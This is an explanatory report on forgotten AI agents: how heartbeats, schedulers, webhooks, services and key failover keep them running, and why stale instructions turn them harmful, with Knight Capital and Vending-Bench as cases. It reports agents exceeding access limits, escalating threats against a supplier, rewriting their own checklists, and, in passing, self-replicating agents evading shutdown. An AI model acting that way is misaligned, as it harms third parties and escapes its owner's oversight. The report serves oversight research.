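# Forgotten AI agents: whether they keep running after their use ends, and how they can be found and stopped

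## What is a forgotten AI agent, and why does anyone worry about it?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to work towards a goal that someone set. The model works over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through other programs. A forgotten agent is one that can still act although nobody is keeping track of it. People worry about such agents because they can stay able to act long after anyone wants them to, and often nobody would notice.

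Suppose a woman looking for a flat sets up an AI agent in January. Every morning it reads the new rental listings, picks the ones that suit her and writes to the landlords from her email account. She signs a lease in March but doesn't think to tell the agent, and in April it is still arranging viewings. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control and accountability in AI, describes the general problem, which is that the agent stores only the person's instruction and not the purpose behind it. An agent with access to her inbox might find the lease and conclude that the search is over, but nothing in the set-up guarantees that it will.

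### The parts of an agent

The flat-hunting agent has six parts, and they sit in different places.

The language model does the choosing. It usually runs on the servers of the company that sells access to it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the same model serves a great many customers' agents. Between requests it does nothing for this one. (Someone who downloads a freely available model can also run it at home, and then no provider sees the requests.)

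The runtime is an ordinary program that surrounds the model. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, call it "scaffolding" and describe its fairly simple job of writing the prompts that go to the model and converting the model's output into a form that outside systems accept. The runtime may sit on a laptop, on a rented server or on a workplace platform that an employer pays for. Its location makes a good deal of difference to whether an agent is forgotten, because an agent on a laptop normally stops when its owner shuts the lid, while one on a rented server can keep running where its owner doesn't see it.

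Tools are the software the agent uses to act on anything outside itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the examples of fetching information from a website and clicking a button for the user. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an AI assistant with a much wider range, OpenClaw, which people give access to their inbox and calendar, and which can also run programs, browse the internet and connect to chat services such as WhatsApp. The tool usually sits with the runtime, while the thing it reaches, such as a mailbox, belongs to some other company.

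Memory is whatever the runtime saves between runs, typically in files or a database. In this example, it records which landlords the agent has already written to. Credentials are the keys, tokens and accounts that let the agent into other systems. The runtime holds a copy of the key to the woman's mailbox, but the email company decides whether that key still works. Triggers are the events that start the agent's next run. A clock on the server starts the woman's agent, but another agent might start when an email arrives or another system sends a web request.

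Researchers can keep much of an agent's setup in one place. For the case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, they ran agents on an isolated server with persistent storage, a private chat server and an email account for each agent. An ordinary user has little reason to do this, and may have an agent whose parts are spread across three or four companies, none of which sees the whole agent.

Someone can therefore remove one part and leave the others. *Zombie Agent*, a glossary entry from NHIMG, a trade publisher on the security of machine accounts, gives an example. A company retires a finance assistant's prompt and surrounding software, but nobody revokes its token, which still allows changes to the company's business records. Strictly speaking, the token is not an agent, because no model is left to choose anything. It is a different sort of hazard, since whoever finds the token can use it.

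### Running, dormant, orphaned, forgotten

Two questions help to sort these agents: whether the agent is doing anything, and whether anybody is minding it.

An agent is enabled as long as a trigger could start it and its credentials would work. It is running if it keeps starting up, even if it works for only two minutes a day. It is dormant if it is enabled but has not run for a set period, such as 60 days. This cutoff is a convention and can mislead, since an agent that prepares a tax return every spring is dormant for most of the year even though it works as its owner intended.

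In recent designs for agent software, closing the program doesn't prove that the agent is finished, which is easy to miss. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime for agents that extend and improve themselves, in which an agent can be running, asleep or done. Retiring an agent is a separate operation that removes its authority, so that nothing can run as that agent again. This implies that an agent that is merely "done" keeps its authority until someone retires it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a reference architecture that separates an agent's lasting identity from its running instance, a sensible choice that lets the agent restart or move to another machine with its authority intact.

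Someone may be keeping track of the agent, or may be responsible for it but have lost track, as the woman with the new lease has. The agent may also be orphaned, with no living, present or identifiable person responsible for it. In each of these three cases the agent may be active or inactive, which gives six combinations.

| | Running | Dormant |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone keeps track** | An agent sorts a shop's orders, and the shopkeeper checks its work every evening. | An agent prepares a family's tax return each spring, and the family has the date in the calendar. |
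| **An owner exists but has lost track (forgotten)** | The flat-hunter's agent still writes to landlords in April. | A student's agent waits for emails from a course that ended last year. |
| **No owner is left (orphaned, and usually forgotten too)** | A club's agent posts meeting notices after the club has dissolved. | A dead man's agent waits to answer letters to an address that nobody writes to any more. |

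Some agents are both orphaned and forgotten, but an agent can be one without the other. The flat-hunter's agent is forgotten but has an owner, who would switch it off if one of the landlords complained to her. An agent may also be orphaned but not forgotten, as when an IT department has it on its list and knows it is running, but can find nobody who can explain what it is for. Two of NHIMG's workplace examples involve agents that have lost their owners. A procurement agent keeps querying suppliers' systems months after its owner has left the company, and a code-review agent keeps merging changes after the product team has dissolved. NHIMG names no companies, so these are illustrations rather than documented cases.

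*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers the extreme case of orphaning, in which an agent's owner dies. It is design fiction, written as a technical standard from the year 2035, under which people inherit agents that run on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly). Its premise is more realistic. The paper points out that logging, oversight and liability all depend on the person who funds an agent and answers for it, and that this person's death breaks the link without alerting anyone. The standard also covers owners who abandon their agents or lose their keys. An owner who loses the keys still remembers the agent and can be held responsible for it, so the agent is neither orphaned nor forgotten, but it may be just as hard to stop.

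It can become unclear who owns an agent even while everyone involved is still there. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* warns that when an agent persists across several systems, its actions may not be clearly attributable to any one human operator. If three departments share an agent, each may assume that another is watching it.

Answering these two questions doesn't show whether an agent does harm. The club's agent may post notices for years to a page nobody visits, without bothering anyone. An agent can also do damage while its owner is watching it closely. Claims that an agent is enabled, that it is running and that it is harmful each need separate evidence.

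Forgotten agents differ from sleeper agents and from rogue replication. A model with a hidden trigger trained into it is often called a sleeper agent. Its danger lies in the model itself, so it can appear even in an agent whose owner monitors it closely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for an agent that copies itself, secures computing power and evades shutdown. Such an agent needs considerable skill to survive, while a forgotten agent can survive just because its owner neglects it.

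### Jonathan Zittrain's argument

Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, described the worry for a general audience in *The Atlantic* in July 2024. He discussed it at greater length that October in a Lawfare podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (2024), by Zittrain, Frazier and Patja. He distinguishes agents from other software by degree, using three qualities that he compares to dials. The further someone turns them up from 0 towards 11, the more of an agent the system is. The Berkman Klein Center's *Controlling AI Agents* (2024) quotes this comparison.

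Zittrain begins with planning. A person who tells a computer exactly what to do is naturally responsible for the result. With an agent, the person supplies only a broad goal, and the language model produces the steps, which it can then feed back to itself as instructions. He warns that the model may use methods its user would never have approved, or keep doing something that was reasonable before circumstances changed, often because other people's agents arrived.

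His illustration of the second danger is older than today's language models. Two booksellers on Amazon appear to have had automatic pricing rules for the same used book. One kept its price 1 per cent below its rival's. The other, which probably had no copy and meant to buy the rival's if an order came in, kept its price about 30 per cent above. The book reached roughly $2.4 million. On those rough figures each round of repricing adds nearly 29 per cent, so a $20 book needs only about 46 rounds to get there, and in every round both rules do just what their owners wanted. (Zittrain puts the stock market's flash crash of 2010 in the same family.)

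AI systems also differ in how much they can act outside the chat window. A chatbot produces words, and a person decides what to do about them. Zittrain was shocked by how quickly companies connected models to services that can order a pizza or place a trade, so that a model's output can trigger an action directly. The *Atlantic* article calls this "a crossing of the blood-brain barrier between digital and analog, bits and atoms", in a passage reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *We Need to Control AI Agents Now* (2024). Software could ask the user's permission before each step, but Zittrain has limited trust in that safeguard because people click yes to any prompt that blocks something they want, such as the dancing hamster in his example.

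*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes much the same first two distinctions as Zittrain. Agents differ from chatbots by acting directly on the world, and from traditional software by adapting to loose instructions. Toner and colleagues list four marks of an agent: complex goals, complex environments, independent planning and direct action. Zittrain's remaining quality is persistence, meaning that someone can set an agent going and forget it. Neither of the other accounts lists this as a separate mark.

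Zittrain compares an agent to a moving object in physics. He says its motion can be Newtonian, continuing until something stops it, rather than Aristotelian, lasting only while something pushes it. Many paid services are Aristotelian because they continue only while the customer keeps paying. Each payment is a chance to ask whether the service is still worth having, and it leaves a trail back to a person. But people can already reserve a web address for ten years by paying in advance, and Zittrain sees no obstacle to buying ten years of computing the same way, or to endowing a program on a blockchain with enough money to keep it running, much as a cemetery plot is endowed for its upkeep. The person who started the agent "might be long gone" without any effect on what it does. In his nastiest example, someone puts up $500 for a bot to make a named person miserable wherever that person appears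 online, and then forgets the grudge.

An agent can keep running after everyone has stopped thinking about it. Unlike a moving body in Newton's physics, though, it needs electricity, computing time and credentials that other systems still accept, and somebody has to pay for the first two. Its persistence comes from the setup around the model, such as a schedule, a prepaid server or a key with no expiry date. The model's capability has little to do with it, so even a weak agent can persist for years.

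In 2024 much of this was still a forecast. When Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a specific book at a library branch in Washington, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Agents of that generation usually got stuck, which limited what they could do unattended. By March 2026 Krebs on Security was describing OpenClaw as software that acts on its user's behalf without waiting for commands. *Who Can Say No?*, from October 2026, defines an agent as "a one-time instruction that keeps running", which makes the quality Zittrain had to add to the usual definitions the core of its own.

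Forgetting agents would matter less if someone could look up which ones exist. Zittrain complains that there is "no inventory" recording where people have embedded AI models, who set them up, how they work or what people first expected of them. He compares the models to asbestos, which was useful and widely installed in walls, but became a problem after people had lost track of where it was. Labelling it during installation would have been far easier than searching for it later. He therefore proposes acting early, with measures such as a preset limit on an agent's steps and a sort of licence plate.

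Companies also seem to have trouble keeping track of their own agents. *Who Can Say No?* cites a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations found unapproved agents running, but it cautions that the figure is rough. The survey was done for a company that sells control tools. Employees may be using some of these agents every day, so the figure is better evidence of missing records than of abandoned agents.

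Zittrain also compares agents with space junk. Launching things is useful, but nobody is responsible for clearing them up. When two pieces of junk collide, the fragments go on to hit others, until in the worst case the debris makes it hard to leave the planet. He counts tracking the larger pieces as a start, because then somebody knows where they are. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Space trash* (2026), space networks track roughly 40,000 objects, of which about 11,000 are active satellites, so nearly three quarters of the catalogue is junk. The catalogue misses a great deal (the European Space Agency estimates that there are more than 1.2 million objects larger than a centimetre), but it does show what share of the known objects is dead. Nobody keeps a comparable catalogue of agents across the internet.

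The comparison with space debris is looser in other respects. No one can switch off a fragment of a satellite, but a forgotten agent usually depends for every run on companies that could refuse to serve it. Collisions between fragments also create more fragments, while crowding alone does not create more agents, because one agent would have to set up another. However, an agent is harder to predict than a fragment, whose path trackers can calculate, because the agent reads new information on each run and its model chooses again what to do.

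## What wakes an agent nobody is using, and what would stop it without help?

A forgotten agent runs only if a trigger starts it, its runtime is up, and the model's provider still accepts its requests. To affect other systems, it also needs credentials that still work. The open-source assistant OpenClaw shows how long these conditions can last without an owner's attention.

### Heartbeats

*The Lobster in the Machine*, from the United Nations University, explains that OpenClaw's runtime is the Gateway, a single long-lived program that sits between the owner's chat apps, the agent's tools and a language model. In the version that researchers used for *Agents of Chaos* in February 2026, the Gateway started the agent every 30 minutes by default. It sent the model a prompt to follow a checklist in HEARTBEAT.md and raise anything that needed attention. If nothing did, the model returned a fixed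 all-clear phrase, which the Gateway suppressed, so the owner saw nothing.

Only the closing reply is withheld from the owner's chat, so an agent might still answer three emails, return the all-clear and leave no message there. It could also edit the checklist and its other instruction files, so the list it followed in October might not be the one its owner wrote in March.

The developers have since rebuilt this mechanism. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first setup now creates an ordinary scheduled job called the "Proactive check", which again runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider supplies a different interval. The job waits until the agent is idle and sends anything worth reporting to the owner as a direct message. The checklist has moved from the file into a database, where the agent can still rewrite it during a run, and a check that finds nothing to report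 still sends no message. If the owner deletes the job, restarting the Gateway doesn't bring it back. The job also skips its runs if the checklist is emptied, but not if the checklist is removed.

A heartbeat needs a running Gateway, an active scheduler, an enabled job and a model that responds, but it doesn't need anyone to have used the agent recently. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, works in much the same way. According to the company's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, an idle session wakes without a new message, and if the program was off for several intervals, it runs only one heartbeat when it returns.

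But an agent can wake up without doing anything. The researchers kept six agents running around the clock, and people started most of what those agents did. The agents could have written themselves lists of steps to work through at each heartbeat, but they almost never did. They kept asking for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act on their own. Faulty scheduling may explain part of this, because before an upgrade on 10 February, scheduled tasks often failed to start. But even after the upgrade, the researchers didn't see agents plan this way unless someone told them to.

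*Agents of Chaos* describes an agent with a standing instruction to check its email and respond when appropriate. It replied again and again to messages it had already answered, because nobody had specified when to stop. The researchers needed several days of revisions to find a rule that worked, which was to answer only unread mail. A forgotten agent would have nobody to make those revisions.

I would expect most forgotten agents with nothing but a default heartbeat to wake, find nothing and go quiet again.

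An agent with an open-ended instruction is more worrying, and OpenClaw makes it easy to leave one behind. OpenClaw's *Automation* describes "standing orders", which give an agent permanent authority over a defined area of work. The runtime inserts these orders into every session. Observations of six agents over a few weeks, on models from early 2026, are too limited to show how often such instructions go wrong.

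### Scheduled jobs

A heartbeat prompts the model with a broad question at fixed intervals, while a scheduled job has its own specific instruction, such as sending a report at nine each morning. The scheduler runs in the Gateway, not the model, as OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains, so no job starts while the Gateway is down. But the Gateway saves its jobs in a database, so they survive a restart.

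One-off jobs delete themselves once they succeed. Recurring jobs continue unless someone has arranged for them to end. By default, OpenClaw cuts off a run in its own session after 60 minutes, but the next run still starts on schedule. Some jobs also have permission to delete themselves. With it, the flat-hunting agent could remove its own schedule after finding the signed lease, if the model concluded that the search was over.

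People can end up with a recurring job without opening a settings page. When someone makes a similar request several times, an OpenClaw agent offers to schedule it, and the person only has to confirm a sentence such as "every weekday at 07:00". The developers chose to enable these jobs immediately, reasoning that the scheduler monitors enabled jobs and reports failures, whereas a disabled job awaiting approval could go unnoticed.

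A clock can also start a small script instead of the model. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* gives the example of a script that checks the status of a software build and calls the model only when the status has changed. Such a script can run every 30 seconds. When it finds no change, the scheduler updates a counter but adds nothing to the job's run history. If the status never changes, the agent can go for years without a model run and still be ready to act. It would count as dormant by any test based on model runs, even though its script is still running.

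Commercial products offer similar schedules. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps companies keep their cloud services working, has scheduled tasks for health checks, cost reports and monitoring. The agent runs in Microsoft's cloud, so these tasks run even when the laptop of the employee who set it up is off. Microsoft's *Automation* describes a single page that lists every task and trigger on an agent. Hermes is closer to OpenClaw. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* describes a scheduler inside a long-running program, with jobs saved to a file.

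### Webhooks, messages and other agents

A webhook lets another system start the agent by sending a request, as a shop's website might do for each new order. OpenClaw leaves webhooks off by default. According to OpenClaw's *Inbound webhooks*, the Gateway must be running for them to work, and every request must carry a secret token. Without that check, anyone who found the webhook's address could start the agent. The agent will keep waking only if the other system keeps sending requests. That may well go on for years, since whoever runs that system may not know that an agent receives them. Azure SRE Agent also accepts requests from alerting systems, software-build pipelines and any other program that can send one.

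Disabling OpenClaw's scheduler stops scheduled heartbeats but leaves manual and event-driven wake-ups available, according to the *v2026.8.1* release notes. An owner who disables it and sees no further activity may reasonably conclude that the agent is finished, even though a request or event could still wake it.

An incoming message can wake an agent in a similar way. The agent needs a mailbox or chat account that still exists, a login that still works and someone to write to it. The sender needn't have the agent in mind, because an old email address keeps receiving newsletters and automatic notices. OpenClaw's watcher for ordinary mailboxes guards against this. It is off by default, accepts mail only from authenticated senders on a list, and starts a restricted agent that can't send or change mail. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had far more freedom and answered routine emails on their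 own.

The message may also come from another agent. Some of the agents in that study could write to one another, and OpenClaw lets an agent start helper agents for parts of a task. The receiving agent needs no schedule of its own, but the sender has to be awake, so a timer, a person or an outside event must have started the chain. One forgotten agent with a daily timer could therefore keep waking several others. Someone who inspected only those others would find no schedule and might think they were dormant.

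### Services that restart the program

All of these triggers need a running Gateway, and the operating system can keep it running. OpenClaw's *Daemon* describes how to install the Gateway as a background service using the standard service managers on Mac, Linux and Windows. This service keeps the Gateway available so that a clock or a message can start the agent on a task, but it doesn't start tasks itself.

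An owner can mistakenly think an agent is off. OpenClaw warns its users that quitting its Mac app does not stop a Gateway that runs as a service, because the system keeps it running. The service needs a machine with power and an installation that nobody has removed, but it doesn't need an open window, so a person who has closed the app may see no sign that it is still running.

### What a year of heartbeats costs

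An agent that wakes every 30 minutes runs 48 times a day, or 17,520 times a year. If each run sends the model 10,000 tokens (the word fragments providers charge by) at $2 per million, a year's input comes to about 175 million tokens and costs about $350. Output and any server rental add to the bill, though a reply that nothing needs attention is only a few tokens long.

The amount of text in each request makes an enormous difference. Earlier documentation from OpenClaw puts a heartbeat at about 100,000 tokens if the agent sends its full conversation history, and at 2,000 to 5,000 if each run starts afresh. At the same assumed price, the year's input would cost:

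| Input per wake-up | Input per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 35 million tokens | $70 |
| 5,000 tokens | 88 million tokens | $175 |
| 10,000 tokens | 175 million tokens | $350 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1.75 billion tokens | $3,504 |

The cost rises in step with the price, so a model at $5 per million tokens would turn the $350 into $876.

A bill of $350 a year is about $29 a month. Someone who buys nothing else from the provider would probably notice it on a card statement. Someone who uses the same account for daily work would see only a somewhat larger total, and in a company that spends thousands of dollars a month on AI, probably nobody would ask about it. The provider sees a customer who pays on time. At 100,000 tokens per run, the bill approaches $300 a month, so an agent that uses many tokens is more likely to be found than one that uses few.

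Some heartbeats may not produce a separate charge, which makes the bill a weaker clue that an agent is still running. The release notes for OpenClaw v2026.8.1 include a fix that keeps automated heartbeats on Anthropic's models within the user's subscription. A script that calls the model only when something changes also incurs no model fees while it waits, and earlier OpenClaw documentation suggests running heartbeats on a small model on the owner's computer.

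### When the money runs out

Most people would probably count on an expired card or an empty balance to stop an agent. If the agent has only one way to pay for its model and no income of its own, the provider will eventually refuse its requests. But the owner may have set up the runtime with keys for several providers. claw.so's *Model failover* describes how an earlier version of OpenClaw handled this. When an account ran out of credit, the software set it aside for five hours, doubled the wait after each further failure up to 24 hours, and tried the next account or provider in the meantime. An agent with a second key could therefore keep running at the owner's expense, and even one with a single key could start working again if the owner topped up the account for an unrelated reason.

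Newer versions of OpenClaw no longer keep retrying scheduled jobs after a permanent billing failure, and they disable a recurring job after ten failed runs in a row. OpenClaw's *Managing jobs* lists waits between attempts that grow from 30 seconds to an hour, so a half-hourly job that fails every time should reach ten failures within a day. The owner gets a notice explaining how to turn the job back on.

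However, a job that runs successfully but can't deliver its report doesn't count towards the ten failures, so an agent that sends its reports to a deleted chat channel can keep working with nobody reading them. Older heartbeats could skip a run that had nowhere to deliver its result, but those migrated to the new design run anyway.

A monthly budget may only interrupt an agent. Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available models, gives its paying subscribers $2 of credit each month for running models, according to its guide *Liberate your OpenClaw*. At the price and request size assumed above, this would cover 100 heartbeats, so an agent that kept trying would work for about two days each month and fail for the rest. From outside, it could look as if it had stopped. OpenClaw's newer rules make this less likely, because the job would probably have disabled itself before the next credit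 arrived.

### Expired credentials and retired models

The effect of an expired credential depends on what it gave access to. If it gave access to the model, OpenClaw first tries any other credentials it has for the same provider, then a fallback model if the owner has configured one. OpenClaw's *Model failover* describes this order. If the credential gave access to a mailbox, the agent can still wake and use its other tools, but it can't read the mail.

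Such a failure may not stop the schedule. OpenClaw recognises a formal refusal from a tool as an error, but not ordinary text from the model. If the model writes that it couldn't open the mailbox, the run may therefore count as a success, and the agent may keep trying every half hour. Many credentials also have no fixed expiry date. Some services cancel a login after months without use, but an agent that checks its mailbox every 30 minutes keeps the login in use.

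Companies regularly retire old models, but this stops an agent only if its runtime asks for that exact model and has no alternative. When a provider reports that a model has been retired, OpenClaw switches straight to the configured fallback and shows an error only if there isn't one. A provider can also redirect the old name to a successor. Some owners choose a name that always points to the newest version, so the agent carries on without an error, using a model its owner has never tried on the task.

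### Changed interfaces

An update to OpenClaw can cut an agent off from its work. Since v2026.8.1, the software has not read the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md while running. Owners of older installations have to run a repair command to move the checklist into the new system, and the command converts only the kinds of heartbeat settings that the developers shipped from July 2026 onwards. If an owner updates the program without running the command, the agent could stop getting instructions from the old checklist. If nobody updates the program, the old version keeps using the file.

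Changes in other companies' services are harder to avoid. An ordinary script that fills in a web form will usually fail when the layout changes, but an agent can read the new page and try again. *Agents of Chaos* gives mixed evidence on how well this works. The agents often got stuck while setting up their tools, and the researchers had to step in. Yet one agent set up an entire email service over several hours by comparing providers and correcting its own mistaken assumptions. More capable models should get past more of these obstacles, so a changed interface is less likely to stop an agent than it was to stop older software.

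### Machines that go off and come back

Switching off the machine stops the runtime at once, but often only temporarily. If the owner has installed the Gateway as a service, it can start again with the computer (on a Mac, when the user logs in). The scheduler then reads its jobs from the database and, by default, catches up on recurring work it missed. Owners can turn off this catch-up to avoid stale reminders. OpenClaw also recovers a one-off job that a shutdown interrupted, however overdue, as long as the job hadn't begun to deliver its result. Switching on an old laptop may therefore restart its agent.

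A hosting provider normally removes a rented server some time after the rent stops. If the owner has paid for ten years in advance, as Zittrain imagined, the server could run for a decade without another payment. Prepaying for the server doesn't necessarily pay for the model, however. An agent that calls a commercial model still depends on a second account, and an expired card there could leave the server running for years with an agent that can no longer use its model.

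An open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, removes that dependence if it runs on the same machine. Hugging Face's guide covers both this setup and open models on rented servers, which still require an account and a token. A local model has no charge per request, and no provider can withdraw it or refuse to serve it. The remaining cost is mostly electricity. A small computer that draws 20 watts on average uses about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $35 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A larger model would use more power, but even several times that amount could go unnoticed in a household's bill.

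Such an agent could keep waking until the hardware failed or somebody unplugged it. It would still need an internet connection and working credentials to affect anyone else, so an email company could lock it out of its mailbox but could not stop the program.

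## Why would an agent that once did no harm do harm later?

An agent can become harmful because its instruction stays the same while circumstances change. When the flat-hunter told her agent to write to landlords, she took for granted that she still needed a flat, that the addresses in the listings belonged to people with flats to let, and that the agent's notes on whom it had contacted were correct. The runtime has no record of these assumptions, so it can't check whether they still hold.

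### How an instruction goes stale

The simplest case is an agent that keeps pursuing a goal its owner has already reached or no longer wants. The emails it sends in April are as polite and accurate as the ones it sent in February, but now a landlord keeps a Saturday morning free for a viewing nobody will attend. Because the emails all go through, nobody gets an error message showing that something is wrong.

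An agent can also start doing harm because an address or tool it uses has changed. Suppose a club's agent emails the membership list, including phone numbers, to the treasurer's address at the club's domain every month. If the club lets the domain lapse and a stranger buys it, the agent will send the list to the stranger.

Stored memory can go out of date too. If an agent's notes record that a supplier hasn't delivered, the agent may keep demanding goods that arrived the next day.

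The model behind an agent may change, for instance when a provider retires it and redirects its name to a successor, and the new model may behave differently on the same instruction. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to four generations of OpenAI's models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and introduced ordinary errors. Five of the 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour they counted, including searching well beyond the task and getting round limits on access, became more common with each newer model. The newer models had fewer runs than GPT-5, so the trend is tentative, but it suggests that an owner who tested an agent on one model can't assume it will behave the same way on the next.

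Finally, other automated systems may begin to respond to the agent. An agent that answers every email is harmless until it gets a message from another agent that does the same, because the two can then keep replying to each other indefinitely.

A changed meaning and an unexpected response caused two older failures, one at a stockbroker and one on Amazon. Both are good evidence of what happens when people stop checking automatic rules. Neither involved a language model, so they can't show whether one would have detected the problem.

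### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the causes. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

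Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares traded and stop the small orders once the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer stop when the customer's order was full. This had no effect for seven years because nothing called the code.

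In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a setting attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the new code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

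On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag still activated Power Peg, and the server kept sending small orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. Others in the market were affected too. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

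Part of Knight's order system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but this information never reached the router. The flat-hunter's agent has the same problem if her signed lease is in a folder it doesn't read.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The firm had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no program enforced it.

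The first attempt at a repair made things worse. Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but Power Peg was still on those servers too, so the same flag now activated it there. People who don't know that an old program is still there can't predict what will happen when they change something around it. Power Peg's nine years without incident weren't evidence that it was safe, because it hadn't been running.

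The SEC also describes a smaller loss from stale data. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster drill with test data, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks kept using that data to quote prices, losing nearly $7.5 million. Knight tightened the controls on that system but still could not test whether its other systems were relying on old data. The SEC (2013) later announced that the firm would pay $12 million over the August 2012 losses, in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

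### Two pricing rules on Amazon

Zittrain told the story of the two Amazon booksellers from memory and gave about a tenth of the actual top price. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen (2011), records the prices as they rose. His lab wanted a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

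Eisen worked out both sellers' rules from the prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Over one full cycle, bordeebook's price is therefore multiplied by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The price grew by 26.8 per cent a day, doubling about every three days. On the second day Eisen saw bordeebook asking $3,536,675.57, and eight more cycles at that rate give a price within $100 of the book's actual peak, $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

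The price rises without limit whenever the two factors multiply to more than 1. Since profnath undercut its rival by only 0.17 per cent, almost any mark-up by bordeebook would have made the price climb. If profnath had undercut by 25 per cent, bordeebook's actual mark-up would have driven the price down instead. If the rival had been a person who kept a copy at $40, profnath's rule would have changed its price once, to $39.93. So neither seller could have judged its rule safe by looking at that rule alone, because the result also depended on the other seller's rule.

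On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed. Soon afterwards bordeebook's fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's price. Bordeebook's rule was therefore probably still running and had followed the other price down. If both rules had still been in place, the price would have returned to its peak in about 51 cycles, or just over seven weeks.

Eisen reports no sale at these prices, so the damage was slight. A language model would be much more likely than a fixed rule to reject a price of $23 million for a textbook, particularly with used copies on the same page for $35.54. It might not reject a slower rise. If each run starts afresh and the model is given only that day's price, an increase of half a per cent looks reasonable every day, even though the price grows more than sixfold in a year.

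### Agents left running for a long time

An agent may also go wrong when the rules of its environment stay the same. Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested this in *Vending-Bench* by having language models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings, and it used a second agent for physical jobs such as filling the machine. The model could see the last 30,000 tokens of its history and could keep notes in files and databases. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, for up to 2,000 messages per run, and a run ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

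The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that failed, usually after the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed that morning that the goods had arrived, then got an error when it tried to load them into the vending machine. The agents tended to invent a crisis at this point instead of waiting until the afternoon, as a person would have.

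In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also misread the rules and thought that ten days without sales would end the business. Less than a quarter of the way through the run, it announced that the business was closing. The simulation kept charging $2 a day, which the agent reported as theft in an email addressed to the FBI. Whenever the agent stopped using its tools, the runtime sent the same prompt, "Continue on your mission by using your tools." At message 391, the agent replied that the business was dead and that it would not go on. The runtime was still sending the prompt at message 1,075, by which time the agent's replies had shrunk to nothing.

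This agent was wrong to think its work was over, since the business was open and still had most of its money. The run shows that the runtime will call a model again even after the model concludes that its work is over, though the run doesn't show that a model can recognise an obsolete task.

One reason to build runtimes this way is that an agent may give up too early. An agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash also declared its business a failure, at message 245, but the prompts continued. More than 800 messages later, it reread an old email, noticed the date and worked out that its goods had been delivered after all. It then restocked the machine and made some sales. But repeated prompting also keeps an agent going when it has correctly concluded that it should stop, and the runtime can't distinguish the two cases.

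In another run, an agent using Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on a stale memory. It checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It wrote to the supplier every day, threatening legal action first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's. By then the goods had been in storage for weeks, and the agent was demanding $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

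Most of the decline was less dramatic. On average every model stopped selling before its run ended, and the agents used their tools much less after about 120 simulated days. Full memory, which Backlund and Petersson considered as a cause, doesn't seem to explain this. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled up, and across nine models the date when memory filled up was barely related to the date when sales stopped (a correlation of 0.167). Agents from early 2025 that ran for a long time therefore became frantic only occasionally and tended instead to become idle, which is better when nobody is watching them.

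Those models are now old, but running a business over a long period remains hard for agents. *AutoVend* (October 2026) tests them on several vending sites at once, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program with fixed rules for controlling stock. Two other benchmarks from 2026, MerchantBench and E-Commerce Bench, make the task harder with delayed feedback or several online shops. All of these benchmarks measure how well an agent does a job that somebody still wants done. A poor score means lost sales, and is little evidence of what the same agent would do to other people once the job no longer served a purpose.

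### When something blocks the way

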